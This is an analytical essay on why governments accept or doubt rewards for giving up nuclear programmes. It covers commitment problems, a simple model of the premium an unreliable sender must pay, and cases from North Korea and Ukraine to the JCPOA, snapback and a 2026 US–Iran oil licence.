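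On this reading, North Korea traded the same promise twice. But Reardon notes that the Soviet Union never supplied the reactors it had offered in return the first time. North Korea's conduct could be extortion or the response of a government that had kept its side of a bargain and received nothing.

American officials had a similar worry about South Korea. In 1971 the United States agreed to give it $1.5 billion in military aid over five years to reassure it about the withdrawal of some American troops, but President Park Chung Hee went ahead with a nuclear weapons programme anyway. Drezner argues that another inducement in 1975 would have rewarded him for the programme.

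Drezner argues more generally that a government that expects many more disputes with an adversary fears that a reward will strengthen the adversary and make the government itself look easy to exploit. So it threatens first, and offers a reward only if the threat fails. Sanctions also use up some of the adversary's resources, which makes a later reward less dangerous to give. American policy towards North Korea followed this order in 1993 and 1994.

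The objection assumes that governments can reliably turn a nuclear programme into payment. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) suggests that this is difficult. It argues that there is a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear capacity and too much. A government with too little cannot make a believable threat to build a bomb, while one with too much has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop.

Volpe later developed the argument in a book comparing Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. According to New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, the limits of the sweet spot correspond to the capacity to make HEU or plutonium for a weapon, and many governments that tried this kind of bargaining failed. A government hoping for a reward would have to spend years building plants, risk sanctions or an attack, and then stop at about the right point, so starting a programme for a reward is a poor plan.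 This reasoning is weaker for a government that already has the plants, since it may give up little by keeping them as a bargaining chip.

Reardon offers another reply, using a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Kidnappers who want hostages only for the ransom are extorting, and paying them invites more kidnapping. If they had another reason to hold the hostages, a compromise would be weaker evidence of how the payer will respond to future extortion. Similarly, a government that wants a bomb for its own defence gives up something it values when it accepts a deal, so paying it need not encourage governments without that motive. But a government that builds plants only to trade them away for rewards would also claim to fear attack.

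There is also some evidence that rewards can work with autocracies. Drezner examined 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to win concessions by offering aid or threatening to cut it off. Offers of aid succeeded with democracies in 26 cases out of 30 and with other governments in 25 out of 38. Drezner emphasises the gap, which he attributes to democracies being better able to make believable promises, but offers to non-democracies still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. However, these were aid bargains of all kinds, and the United States probably made offers where it expected them to work.

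### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Nincic, Reardon and Drezner agree that a reward must be worth more to the target country than the concession, and that each side must expect the other to deliver. Nincic, Solingen and Reardon agree that a reward's value depends on who holds power in the target country as well as on how much is offered. Nincic and Reardon add that outside pressure can strengthen opponents of a deal.

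Nincic and Solingen differ over what makes a government receptive to rewards. Nincic emphasises its weakness, while Solingen asks which groups support it. If a poor, isolated state is run by its army, Nincic's account suggests that it might accept an offer, but Solingen's suggests that its ruling coalition may have little to gain from trade.

Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from rewards. In a review of research on rewards and sanctions, Elliott quotes Richard Haass and Meghan O'Sullivan's conclusion that engagement mostly suits "modest goals", while Nincic hopes that it can sometimes transform a regime.

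Drezner and Reardon disagree about how adversaries respond to rewards. Drezner expects adversaries to be the most eager to accept a reward, because it would strengthen them for later disputes. Reardon expects them to be suspicious, because trade or technology could make them dependent on an enemy. Drezner also thinks that threatening an adversary first protects the reputation of the government offering the reward, whereas Reardon finds that threats led North Korea to escalate. Both could be right about 1994, if the threat of sanctions made it easier for the United States to offer a deal and harder for North Korea to accept one.

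## Why would a government doubt a promised reward?

A government may refuse a reward it wants because it does not expect the reward to last. In most nuclear bargains, the target has to give up weapons, material or plants early on. It then depends on the sender's goodwill for years, often after the sender has come under new leaders who had no part in the deal and have less to fear from a disarmed country. Senders can make their promises more believable in several ways, but none has reliably stopped a later government from cancelling the reward.

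### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states fight when war is so costly that some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that no authority stands above states to enforce a settlement. If one side will later gain by breaking it, the other may refuse it today, even if each understands the other's aims perfectly. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but neither can trust the other's promise, because each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

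A shift in power can create this problem between states that would both prefer peace. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and a war would destroy 20 of it permanently. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth 56 a year to it on average and 24 to its rival. Both would do better with a 65–35 split. But suppose the stronger state expects its chance of winning to fall to 30 per cent next year. Its rival could then demand at least 56, leaving 44 at most. The rival can promise now to accept 35, but it will have no reason to keep that promise. So the stronger state fights now, and the two states together lose 20 a year.

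*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that several kinds of bargain fail through the same mechanism, in which power shifts by more than the parties save by not fighting. In the example, an expected fall of more than 25 percentage points would be enough to cause this, provided both states care enough about the future. The same problem can arise inside a country, where one Congress cannot bind the next.

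In a nuclear bargain, the target itself causes the shift in bargaining power by disarming. Fearon's closest example is the 1939–40 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more. A nuclear programme is similar, because a government that gives it up has less to bargain with the next time the sender wants something.

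Accepting the reward can also weaken the target. Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar growers came to depend on American buyers. According to Pauly, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor when the agreement came up for renewal.

### How much more must an unreliable sender offer?

A simple calculation shows how doubt raises the price of a deal. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real country. Suppose that:

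- the programme is worth v a year to the target
- the sender pays a reward worth r a year, starting immediately
- in each later year there is a chance q that the reward stops for good
- the target values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's.

If the target keeps its programme, it gets v + dv + d²v + …, which adds up to v/(1 − d), or ten times v when d = 0.9.

If it disarms, it gets r in the first year. Its chance of still getting r is 1 − q in the second year, (1 − q)² in the third, and so on. With discounting, this adds up to r/(1 − d(1 − q)). If the target can never rebuild, it accepts only if this sum is at least v/(1 − d), which rearranges to:

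**r/v ≥ 1 + dq/(1 − d)**

With d = 0.9, the reward must be worth 1.9 times as much as the programme if the yearly risk is 10 per cent, and 3.25 times as much if the risk is 25 per cent.

Now suppose the target can rebuild. When the reward stops, it spends k years with neither the reward nor the programme, then has the programme back for good. From the year the reward stops, its future is worth dᵏv/(1 − d) instead of nothing. Call the value of accepting the deal A. Then:

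A = r + d(1 − q)A + dq × dᵏv/(1 − d)

The target accepts if A is at least v/(1 − d). Substituting that value for A and solving for r gives:

**r/v ≥ 1 + dq(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d)**

The extra reward compensates the target for the risk of losing years of its programme. The fraction (1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) is the number of programme years it stands to lose, with later years counting for less. If d = 0.9 and k = 3, the fraction is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. Multiplying it by dq, the discounted chance that the loss begins next year, gives the extra reward. The table shows the smallest acceptable reward as a multiple of the programme's yearly worth, also with d = 0.9.

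| Time needed to rebuild | 10% yearly risk | 25% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 3 years | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| 10 years | 1.59 | 2.47 |
| Never | 1.90 | 3.25 |

A reward with a 25 per cent yearly risk of being cancelled lasts four years on average. Iran's relief under the JCPOA had lasted about two years and four months when the United States withdrew. One case cannot establish a rate, but it is a reason to take the right-hand column seriously. A snapback clause may raise the risk further by making relief easier to cancel.

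The table also shows why senders and targets disagree about dismantling. A target that can rebuild within a year needs only a small premium, but the sender then gets a pause, as the United States did with North Korea in 1994. To get permanent disarmament, the sender has to offer a much larger premium or become much more reliable.

The calculation treats q as fixed, although disarming may itself raise q by removing the sender's reason to provide the reward. It also assumes that the worst the sender can do is stop providing the reward, but a government that fears an invasion could lose more than that, and the sender might bomb its plants while it rebuilt them. Sanctions enter the calculation only by lowering v, since a programme is worth less to a government that suffers for keeping it. Finally, the calculation treats the target as a single person, whereas the officials who run the programme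 may lose their jobs under a deal that benefits everyone else.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly examines the larger fear, that the sender will punish the target even if it complies. A threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by giving in. But the steps that make a threat credible can weaken that belief. A president can strengthen a threat of sanctions by having Congress write it into law, but may then be unable to lift the sanctions alone. In 2017, for example, Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia over its interference in the 2016 election.

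American governments have focused much more on threats than on assurances. Pauly counted both in the National Security Strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

A sender may punish a target even after the target complies, in order to impress others. In 1975 Cambodia seized an American ship, the Mayaguez. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, to warn anyone else who might take hostages. More often, Pauly argues, the target doubts that the sender will be able to keep its word, for three main reasons.

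A government may doubt a promised reward when another state backs several demands with the same punishment, because meeting one demand may not end the punishment. South Africa faced this problem in the 1980s, when apartheid would have kept it under sanctions whatever the government did about nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand. The Obama administration did this with Iran by negotiating over its nuclear programme and leaving out its missiles and foreign policy.

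Separating the demands makes the promise easier to keep but the reward smaller. Large banks stayed away from Iran partly because American sanctions over missiles and terrorism remained.

A government may also doubt a promised reward when several actors can punish it independently. A coalition makes sanctions stronger, but a government that satisfies one member may still be punished by another. The remedy is to control these potential spoilers or keep them out of the talks. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) demonstrates this argument with the bargaining with Iran. The possible spoilers in that case included Israel, which was not a party to the talks, and Congress, whose role in sanctions relief the Obama administration tried to limit through legislation.

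Pauly thinks it may be enough to sideline spoilers until the parties agree, because it is easier to prevent a bargain than to undo one. The Iran deal is strong evidence against relying on this. Its opponents failed to stop it in 2015, but one of them, Donald Trump, became president and withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

The target may also fear that complying will reveal something that leads to new demands. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe that nothing he did would end the sanctions, and told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

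The remedy for this fear is to show the target how much the sender already knows. American and British officials privately showed Libya intelligence they had gathered on A. Q. Khan's network, so Libya could see that it would reveal little by confessing. This can reassure a government about the secrets the sender has discovered, but not about the others, and it may even show the government which secrets the sender hasn't found. Gaddafi's government never declared several hundred of its chemical shells and bombs.

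Pauly doubts that side payments can solve any of this, because they do not address the target's suspicions. The formula seems to imply the opposite, since a large enough r can make up for any q. Both can be right, depending on what the target fears. A larger reward can compensate for the risk that the payments will stop. It will do little to reassure a government that expects the sender to disarm it and then attack, and an unusually generous offer might make that government more suspicious.

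### Power and a reputation for restraint

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) explains why powerful states often get their way no more than weaker ones, even though they can offer and threaten more. A state that would easily win a war can make a believable threat to start one, but the same strength lets it make new demands after the target has given in. More power therefore makes a state's threats more believable and its promises less so, and the theory leaves open which effect is larger.

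They argue that a powerful state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its bargains and making no further demands on those who complied. That reputation suggests that the state's aims are limited. It also gives the state something to lose, because the state will probably want to bargain again. Only the second effect helps with a true commitment problem, in which the target already understands the state's aims but doubts that the state will have a reason to keep its word.

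In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others read that the United States was. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement dividing another group of islands with Vietnam, and others read that it had continued to press Vietnam for more.

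Greater Chinese power made China's threats more believable but its promises less so. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the promise.

This is useful evidence that people reason as the theory predicts, but it is much weaker evidence of how a government would decide whether to give up a nuclear programme. The respondents had nothing at stake, and they read about one past agreement, whereas a real government can choose from a long and mixed record. An Iranian official weighing an American promise could point to the sanctions relief that Libya received, the bombing of Libya seven years later, or the American withdrawal from the JCPOA while Iran was complying.

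Whether the damage from 2018 lasts depends partly on whom other governments blame. Cebul and colleagues note that a reputation can belong to a leader or to a country, and that it fades with time. If Iran blames President Trump rather than the United States, a later president might be able to start again. But Bell (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, attributes the long-term credibility of American nonproliferation deals to agreement between Democrats and Republicans, which kept policies in place from one administration to the next. If that is right, a new president cannot restore that credibility alone, because the target government also has to consider whether the next president would keep the deal.

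### Is a late deal easier to believe?

The stage a programme has reached also affects what the two sides can promise. Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, argue that a deal is possible only if the two sides would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. They argue that a deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the sender believes the target is close to a bomb.

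The sender can enforce an early deal only with sanctions, but it can enforce a late one with the threat of immediate conflict. That makes cheating more dangerous for the target, so the sender can trust the target more. A late deal also has to be more generous, so a government that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now and keep building. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's abstract, Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals and found support for them.

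A government may trust the sender and still refuse an offer because it is waiting for a better one. In that case, trying to reduce distrust will not change its mind.

The threat of conflict helps deter the target from cheating, but the sender needs a different reason to keep providing benefits. Spaniel (2019) suggests that the weapons programme itself can be that reason, because the target would start building if the benefits stopped. In his model, when a weapon is neither too cheap nor too expensive to build, the sender offers benefits worth as much as the programme, and the target accepts at once.

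This requires a target that is still able to build, which brings back the conflict over dismantling, and a sender that fears the consequences of stopping the reward. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in 2002 even though North Korea could restart its reactor. The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 even though Iran could expand its enrichment. In both cases the American government seems to have thought the deal was bad enough, or pressure promising enough, to justify the risk.

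The timing of military threats can also prevent a deal. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel 2019) considers a sender that cannot credibly threaten to attack now, perhaps because its army is busy elsewhere, but will be able to later. The target knows that if it waits to build weapons, the sender will be able to stop it by force and will no longer need to offer rewards. The target therefore builds them while it can, even though the two sides could have reached a deal if an attack had never been possible.

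### Ways to bind the sender

A legislature can approve a reward so that a president cannot cancel it alone. If that cut the yearly risk of cancellation from 25 to 10 per cent, the reward needed for permanent disarmament would fall from 3.25 to 1.9 times the programme's worth. The target government would also see from the vote how many of the president's opponents support the deal.

The Nunn-Lugar programme is the best evidence for this approach. Its sponsors came from both parties, Congress put it into law, and it was still operating under its third president when the last Ukrainian missile silo was destroyed in 2001. But a legislature also has to fund what it approves, and Congress can refuse the money each year. Ratifying a treaty also doesn't prevent a government from leaving it, as North Korea showed with the NPT. And seeking a vote gives opponents a chance to defeat the deal or add conditions,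 as when Ukraine's parliament added conditions in 1993.

Paying in advance avoids the problem of future leaders. With d = 0.9 and a 25 per cent yearly risk, the target would accept a single payment of ten times v in place of 3.25 times v each year. A sender that kept up the yearly payments would spend 32.5 times v in today's terms, more than three times as much. A sincere sender therefore has a strong reason to pay early, but it would lose its money if the target then kept the programme.

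Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the target complies, is meant to protect both sides, but it protects the target only if the third party is willing and able to refuse the sender. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in South Korea in return for the release of five American detainees. In September Iran freed them, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its release. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again, and Iran could not use it.

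A government may also doubt a third party's guarantee. Pauly cites Barbara Walter's argument that outsiders can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security, but no outsider can do the same when the side most likely to break its word is a great power. Russia, one of the three powers that gave Ukraine assurances, later invaded it.

Adding countries to a deal can make its reward less reliable. Suppose three governments each have a 10 per cent chance of dropping out each year, independently of one another. If the reward needs all three, the yearly risk of losing it is 27 per cent. If any one of them could supply it alone, the risk is 0.1 per cent. The reactors promised to North Korea were close to the first case, since South Korea and Japan were paying for most of the work and either could hold it up. The JCPOA looked more like the second, until the failure of INSTEX showed that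 Europe could not replace what the United States had withdrawn.

Small matched steps have a better record, and a model by Fearon, which Powell describes, helps to explain why. In the model, two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger, and they never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Ukraine's monthly exchange of warheads for fuel and Iran's eight instalments both kept the possible loss at each step small.

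In the same model, the conceding state accepts each demand because fighting over it would be no better, so it can lose a great deal without the bargaining ever breaking down. Matched steps make it safer to start disarming, but they do not protect the target after the last step, when it has nothing left to withhold. Ukraine's security assurances were a reward that had to last beyond that point. Some concessions, such as a full account of past nuclear work, are also hard to divide into steps.

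The remaining possibility is to let companies gain a financial interest in the deal, so that they lobby to keep it. This seems to have helped the American purchase of Russian uranium survive several diplomatic quarrels. It had little chance of working in the Iran deal because the United States had kept its own trade embargo, so few American companies stood to lose when it withdrew. Boeing was an exception, but it had not delivered any of the aircraft Iran had ordered. Peugeot and Renault had more at stake, but the French government had no say in whether the United States withdrew. The companies that matter most are those in the country most likely to leave the deal, and they have little reason to invest until they think it will last.

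## Does a reward that can be withdrawn sustain compliance?

Most ways to make a promised reward more credible work by making it harder to cancel. But the states offering rewards often want to be able to stop them the day the target misbehaves. Iran is the main test of this approach. It kept to the JCPOA's nuclear limits while American sanctions relief lasted and for about a year afterwards, then began to exceed them. In 2026 the United States gave Iran a new oil licence, but revoked it after sixteen days because Iran had attacked ships.

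The argument for a reversible reward is that the target's next move can be influenced only by money it has yet to receive. Reversibility also makes an offer easier to defend at home. A senior American official described the June 2026 deal as "a dial", with more relief for better behaviour, according to International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran*.

The argument against making a reward revocable is that it is then worth less to the target. The target discounts the reward for the risk of cancellation, as in the acceptance formula, and companies then discount it again. A trader can sell a cargo of oil under a licence that might end next week, but nobody would rebuild a refinery under one.

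Both arguments can be right, because the target's incentive to comply depends on how much cheating raises its risk of losing the reward. Suppose relief is worth $10 billion a year, and the target has an 80 per cent chance of losing it if it cheats and a 10 per cent chance if it complies. Cheating then costs the target an average of $7 billion a year. If the sender becomes so erratic that a compliant target has a 50 per cent chance of losing the relief anyway, cheating costs only $3 billion, and the relief a compliant target can expect falls from $9 billion to $5 billion. The reward therefore works best if the sender can withdraw it for cheating but for no other reason.

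### Which side can go back?

The effect also depends on whether the target can take back its own concession. The table sorts the main bargains by both questions.

| | Target could fairly easily undo its concession | Target could not easily undo its concession |
|---|---|---|
| Sender could easily withdraw the reward | Taiwan's halt to weapons work, for reactor fuel (1977); North Korea's plutonium freeze, for yearly oil (1994); Iran's JCPOA limits, for sanctions relief (2016); Iran's nuclear standstill and open strait, for an oil licence (2026) | Warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, for security assurances (1994); Libya's centrifuges and HEU, for sanctions relief (2003–2009) |
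| Sender could not easily withdraw the reward | Iran's interim limits, for $4.2 billion of its own money (2014) | Ukraine's warheads, for reactor fuel and debt relief (1994–1996); Kazakhstan's HEU, for about $25 million (1994); Russia's diluted uranium, for cash (1993–2013) |

Some of these bargains could be only partly reversed. KEDO could stop sending oil to North Korea but could not recover what North Korea had burned. Iran could restart its centrifuges after 2016, but it had already shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete.

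Only cases in which the target could resume its program can show whether a reversible reward keeps it compliant. Libya is not one of them, because it could not have recovered its centrifuges in 2011 however badly it felt treated. Taiwan complied, but it also stood to lose American military protection. North Korea kept its plutonium program frozen for eight years while secretly working on uranium enrichment. When both the reward and the concession can be reversed, either side can leave easily, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also more likely to collapse quickly.

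### How snapback worked

The JCPOA's negotiators had a particular difficulty with the UN sanctions. If the Security Council lifted them in the usual way and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto their return. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted on 20 July 2015, avoided this through a procedure known as snapback:

1. A party to the JCPOA that thought another party was breaking it took the complaint to the agreement's joint commission, and foreign ministers could then consider it. This stage was meant to take about five weeks.
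2. If the complaint remained unresolved, the party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If that resolution failed, the six earlier resolutions on Iran, dating from 2006 to 2010, applied again.

The vote was on continuing the relief, so the United States, Britain or France could end it alone with a veto, and a Russian or Chinese veto could not save it. No independent body had to confirm the breach. The procedure shielded existing contracts only if they were also consistent with the old sanctions, so it gave investors little protection.

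The JCPOA records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments "in whole or in part". Using snapback to restore sanctions would therefore probably end the nuclear limits too, which made it a poor response to a small breach. The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### Iran's steps from 2019

In 2018 the United States could restore its own sanctions without using snapback or getting anyone's consent. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for another year while it waited to see what European governments could offer. On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the American withdrawal, President Rouhani announced that Iran would reduce its compliance in stages 60 days apart. He said Iran would reverse these reductions if the remaining parties delivered the promised benefits in oil and banking.

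| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300-kilogram limit on its LEU stock, then the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on developing advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant |
| January 2020 | Says it will no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent |
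| February 2021 | Ends the wider IAEA inspections it had accepted under the JCPOA |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent |

Iran's early steps look like bargaining for the return of the reward. They were small, Iran announced them in advance, and it could have undone most of them within weeks. The later steps also had other causes. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent days after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant.

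Iran's breaches began only after the relief had gone, which supports the view that relief had been sustaining compliance. The delay complicates this a little, since Iran complied for a year without most of the reward, probably because it hoped that Europe would replace it or that the next American president would restore it. Iran could not fully reverse its later steps, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

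### Snapback in 2025

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the agreement. That left Britain, France and Germany, which had opened the JCPOA's dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years to notify the Council. Their threat was weak because American sanctions had already removed most of the value of the relief they could withdraw.

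Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. After the attacks, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The three European governments offered to delay snapback for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They concluded that Iran had not done enough, and notified the Council on 28 August.

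On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, and the EU restored its own on 29 September.

The Europeans probably acted as much because of the calendar as because of Iran's conduct that summer. They would have lost the power in October, when Russia was due to preside over the Council. If the power to withdraw a reward has an expiry date, the states that hold it may use it early for fear of losing it.

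Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken the JCPOA themselves and had not properly followed its dispute procedure, so their notification had no legal force. In October they and Iran told the United Nations that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The European reading seems closer to the resolution's text, which lets any participating state notify the Council and makes the sanctions return automatically. Snapback could therefore get around a veto in the Council. But UN sanctions depend on governments to enforce them, and snapback could not make China, by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil, do so.

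Snapback also made the next reward harder to deliver, because lifting the restored sanctions would take a new Security Council resolution. When the United States promised in June 2026 to end them, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that relief would have to go through a "deeply divided" Council. Snapback did not restore inspections either. Gulf News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions, says nuclear inspectors to return* reported that month that inspectors had not been able to visit Iran since November, though the bombing may explain that better than the sanctions do.

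### Sixteen days of oil sales

The memorandum of 17 June 2026 followed nearly 40 days of war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a ceasefire on 8 April, and an American naval blockade. Five days before the signing, a senior American official said that Iran would get no immediate relief and that any benefit would depend on verified compliance (IANS, *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies*, 2026).

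Paragraph 10 of the deal, as transcribed in Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US*, commits the Treasury to issue waivers for Iranian oil immediately after the signing and "until the termination of sanctions". No paragraph provides for withdrawing them. But the Treasury carried out this commitment through General License X, dated 21 June, which would expire on 21 August and which it could revoke at any time.

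Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the licence was issued because Iran had committed to free transit through the Strait of Hormuz and had agreed to let IAEA inspectors in, Gulf News reported. So from the start, the licence rewarded conduct at sea as well as nuclear restraint.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warned in *OFAC’s General License X and the easing of Iran energy sanctions* (2026) that the Treasury might revoke the licence early if the talks failed, and advised traders to settle in their contracts who would bear that risk. European and British sanctions still applied and could make insurance and finance difficult to obtain. Iran exported more oil during those days, but according to Bloomberg's *Vance Hails ‘Good Day’ of Iran Talks as US Waives Oil Sanctions*, the increase had begun before the licence and was due to the end of the blockade. It is therefore hard to know how much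 the licence itself was worth.

A one-week agreement to stop attacks in the strait then lapsed. Kurdistan 24's *US Treasury Revokes License Allowing Iranian Oil Sales* (2026), citing Axios, says Iran fired at least two missiles at commercial ships on the night of 6 July. The British military reported that projectiles had hit three tankers, and the US revoked the oil license hours later, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026).

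OFAC's official notice of 7 July gives no reason for revoking the oil license (*Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License*, 2026). An unnamed official gave CNBC one, calling the memorandum "entirely performance-based" and Iran's actions in the strait "wholly unacceptable" (Gokmen, *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil*, 2026). American officials had said earlier that they could revoke any benefit at any time (JNS, *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*). The United States also bombed Iran, and an official told CNN that the strikes were "punishment, not proportional" (Iran International, *US strikes on Iran are 'punishment, not proportional,' US official tells CNN*, 2026).

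Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a "blatant violation" of Article 15 of the memorandum and said Iran had acted in complete good faith, according to Chouiref (2026). The text the American official read out has only 14 paragraphs, and the promise of oil waivers is in the tenth, so the ministry may have been using a different version or may have cited the wrong paragraph.

Both governments could find support in the text. The memorandum never used the phrase "performance-based", and paragraph 10 set no condition on the waivers. But in paragraph 5 Iran promised to use its best efforts to give commercial ships safe passage for 60 days, and firing missiles at them is very hard to reconcile with that promise. A party can reasonably withhold its side of a bargain when the other breaks an important term. The memorandum did not specify which breach would justify withdrawing which benefit,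 or who would decide. Paragraph 12 called for a mechanism to monitor both sides, but the United States acted within hours of the attacks.

Revoking the whole licence also weakened the nuclear part of the deal. Iran had agreed to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks, and oil sales were among the few benefits it was already receiving. It lost those sales because of its conduct at sea, regardless of what it was doing with its uranium. Pauly warns about entangling demands in this way.

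### The money that was harder to take back

The United States was much slower to release Iran's frozen funds than to license its oil. On 6 June an adviser to Iran's supreme leader called the release of $24 billion a "test of trust", according to CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Iran says $24b assets row stalls talks* (2026) reports that American officials feared they would lose a key source of leverage if they released money at that stage. The release mattered to both sides because the United States could not take back money Iran had already spent, whereas the Treasury could quickly cancel an oil licence.

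In paragraph 11 of the memorandum, the United States agreed to make the funds fully usable for payments to anyone Iran's central bank chose. Yet on 22 June Vice President JD Vance said that the United States and Qatar would have to approve the spending, and that the money would buy American soybeans, wheat and corn. He also said that nothing had yet been unfrozen, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that some assets had been released. The next day Iran announced an agreement to release $12 billion, but Washington did not confirm it, according to The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026).

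### The talks since July

On the day of the revocation, an American official said negotiators were still working towards a final agreement (Shafaq News, *Washington to revoke license for Iranian oil sales after Hormuz attacks*, 2026). Fighting resumed the next day, and by September the United States was again blockading Iranian ports.

Iran then proposed carrying out a faster version of the June agreement within seven days. *Iran offers seven-day peace plan to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that the United States was reluctant to give up the leverage of the blockade, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were pressing it not to make concessions. In October Araghchi said the Americans had accepted Iran's conditions but wanted to add more clauses. According to Arab News' *Iran says US talks continue through Pakistan, Qatar despite impasse*, the underlying dispute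 was over sequence, with Washington wanting to settle the nuclear issue at the outset and Tehran wanting relief from economic and military pressure first.

The one report of progress in November was Minval Politika's *Ядерный компромисс за миллиарды*, which relayed a claim by unnamed sources that the two sides were nearing a deal to unfreeze $6 billion to $9 billion and let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent. Neither government seems to have confirmed it. But the same month, the Treasury imposed sanctions on four more Iranians over oil sales, according to Fakti's *Tehran insists on a diplomatic solution*, and Araghchi said that the June memorandum was no longer on the table, according to Sada El-Balad's *خطة اليومين..وزير الخارجية الإيراني يكشف شرط بلاده لفتح مضيق هرمز*.

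By then Iran had shortened its proposal to two days. The United States would meet Iran's conditions on the first day, and Iran would reopen the strait on the second. At the end of November, Araghchi said the offer still stood but there was nothing new in the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*. Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* lists seven conditions, including an end to the blockade and American sanctions, the release of the frozen funds, and compensation for war damage.

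Under the two-day plan, Iran would receive its rewards before conceding anything, which would protect it from a repeat of July but shift the risk to the United States. According to Wattan News Agency's *مضيق هرمز في قلب المواجهة*, President Trump said he wanted a real agreement rather than a fake one, and that he might wait until 2027 to decide on his next military step. The same report counts 17 attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz since 1 November.

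### Did the threat of withdrawal fail?

In its simplest form, a reward that can be withdrawn does sustain compliance. But Iran knew it could lose the oil licence and still attacked ships with more than six weeks left on it. Withdrawing the licence did not stop the attacks either.

However, this is weak evidence about reversible rewards in general. Iran claimed a right to control the strait and perhaps to charge ships for using it, which may have mattered more to it than two months of legal oil sales. Israel was still fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Iran had said on 20 June that it was closing the strait again over Israeli attacks there. Sixteen days was also too short for anyone in Iran to come to depend on the licence. The war had stopped only ten weeks before the signing, and it could explain the collapse by itself.

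Distrust is harder to separate from the design of the reward, because the American withdrawal in 2018 helped cause that distrust. If Iranian officials concluded that they would probably lose the new licence whatever they did, the threat of losing it would have done little to deter them from attacking a ship. This explanation fits the comparison of the two risks, but no public evidence shows that they reasoned this way.

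The JCPOA years are a better test because the parties were not at war and the relief lasted long enough to matter. Iran kept to the nuclear limits while it had the relief, which suggests that a reversible reward can sustain compliance for at least a few years. The larger danger in this case appears to have been the side granting the relief, which withdrew it though Iran had not breached the deal.

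### Rules for taking a reward back

Instalments combine permanent rewards with ones that can be withdrawn. Iran keeps each payment it receives, but the next one depends on its conduct. This suits cash, oil and fuel, but not market access, which companies need to rely on for years.

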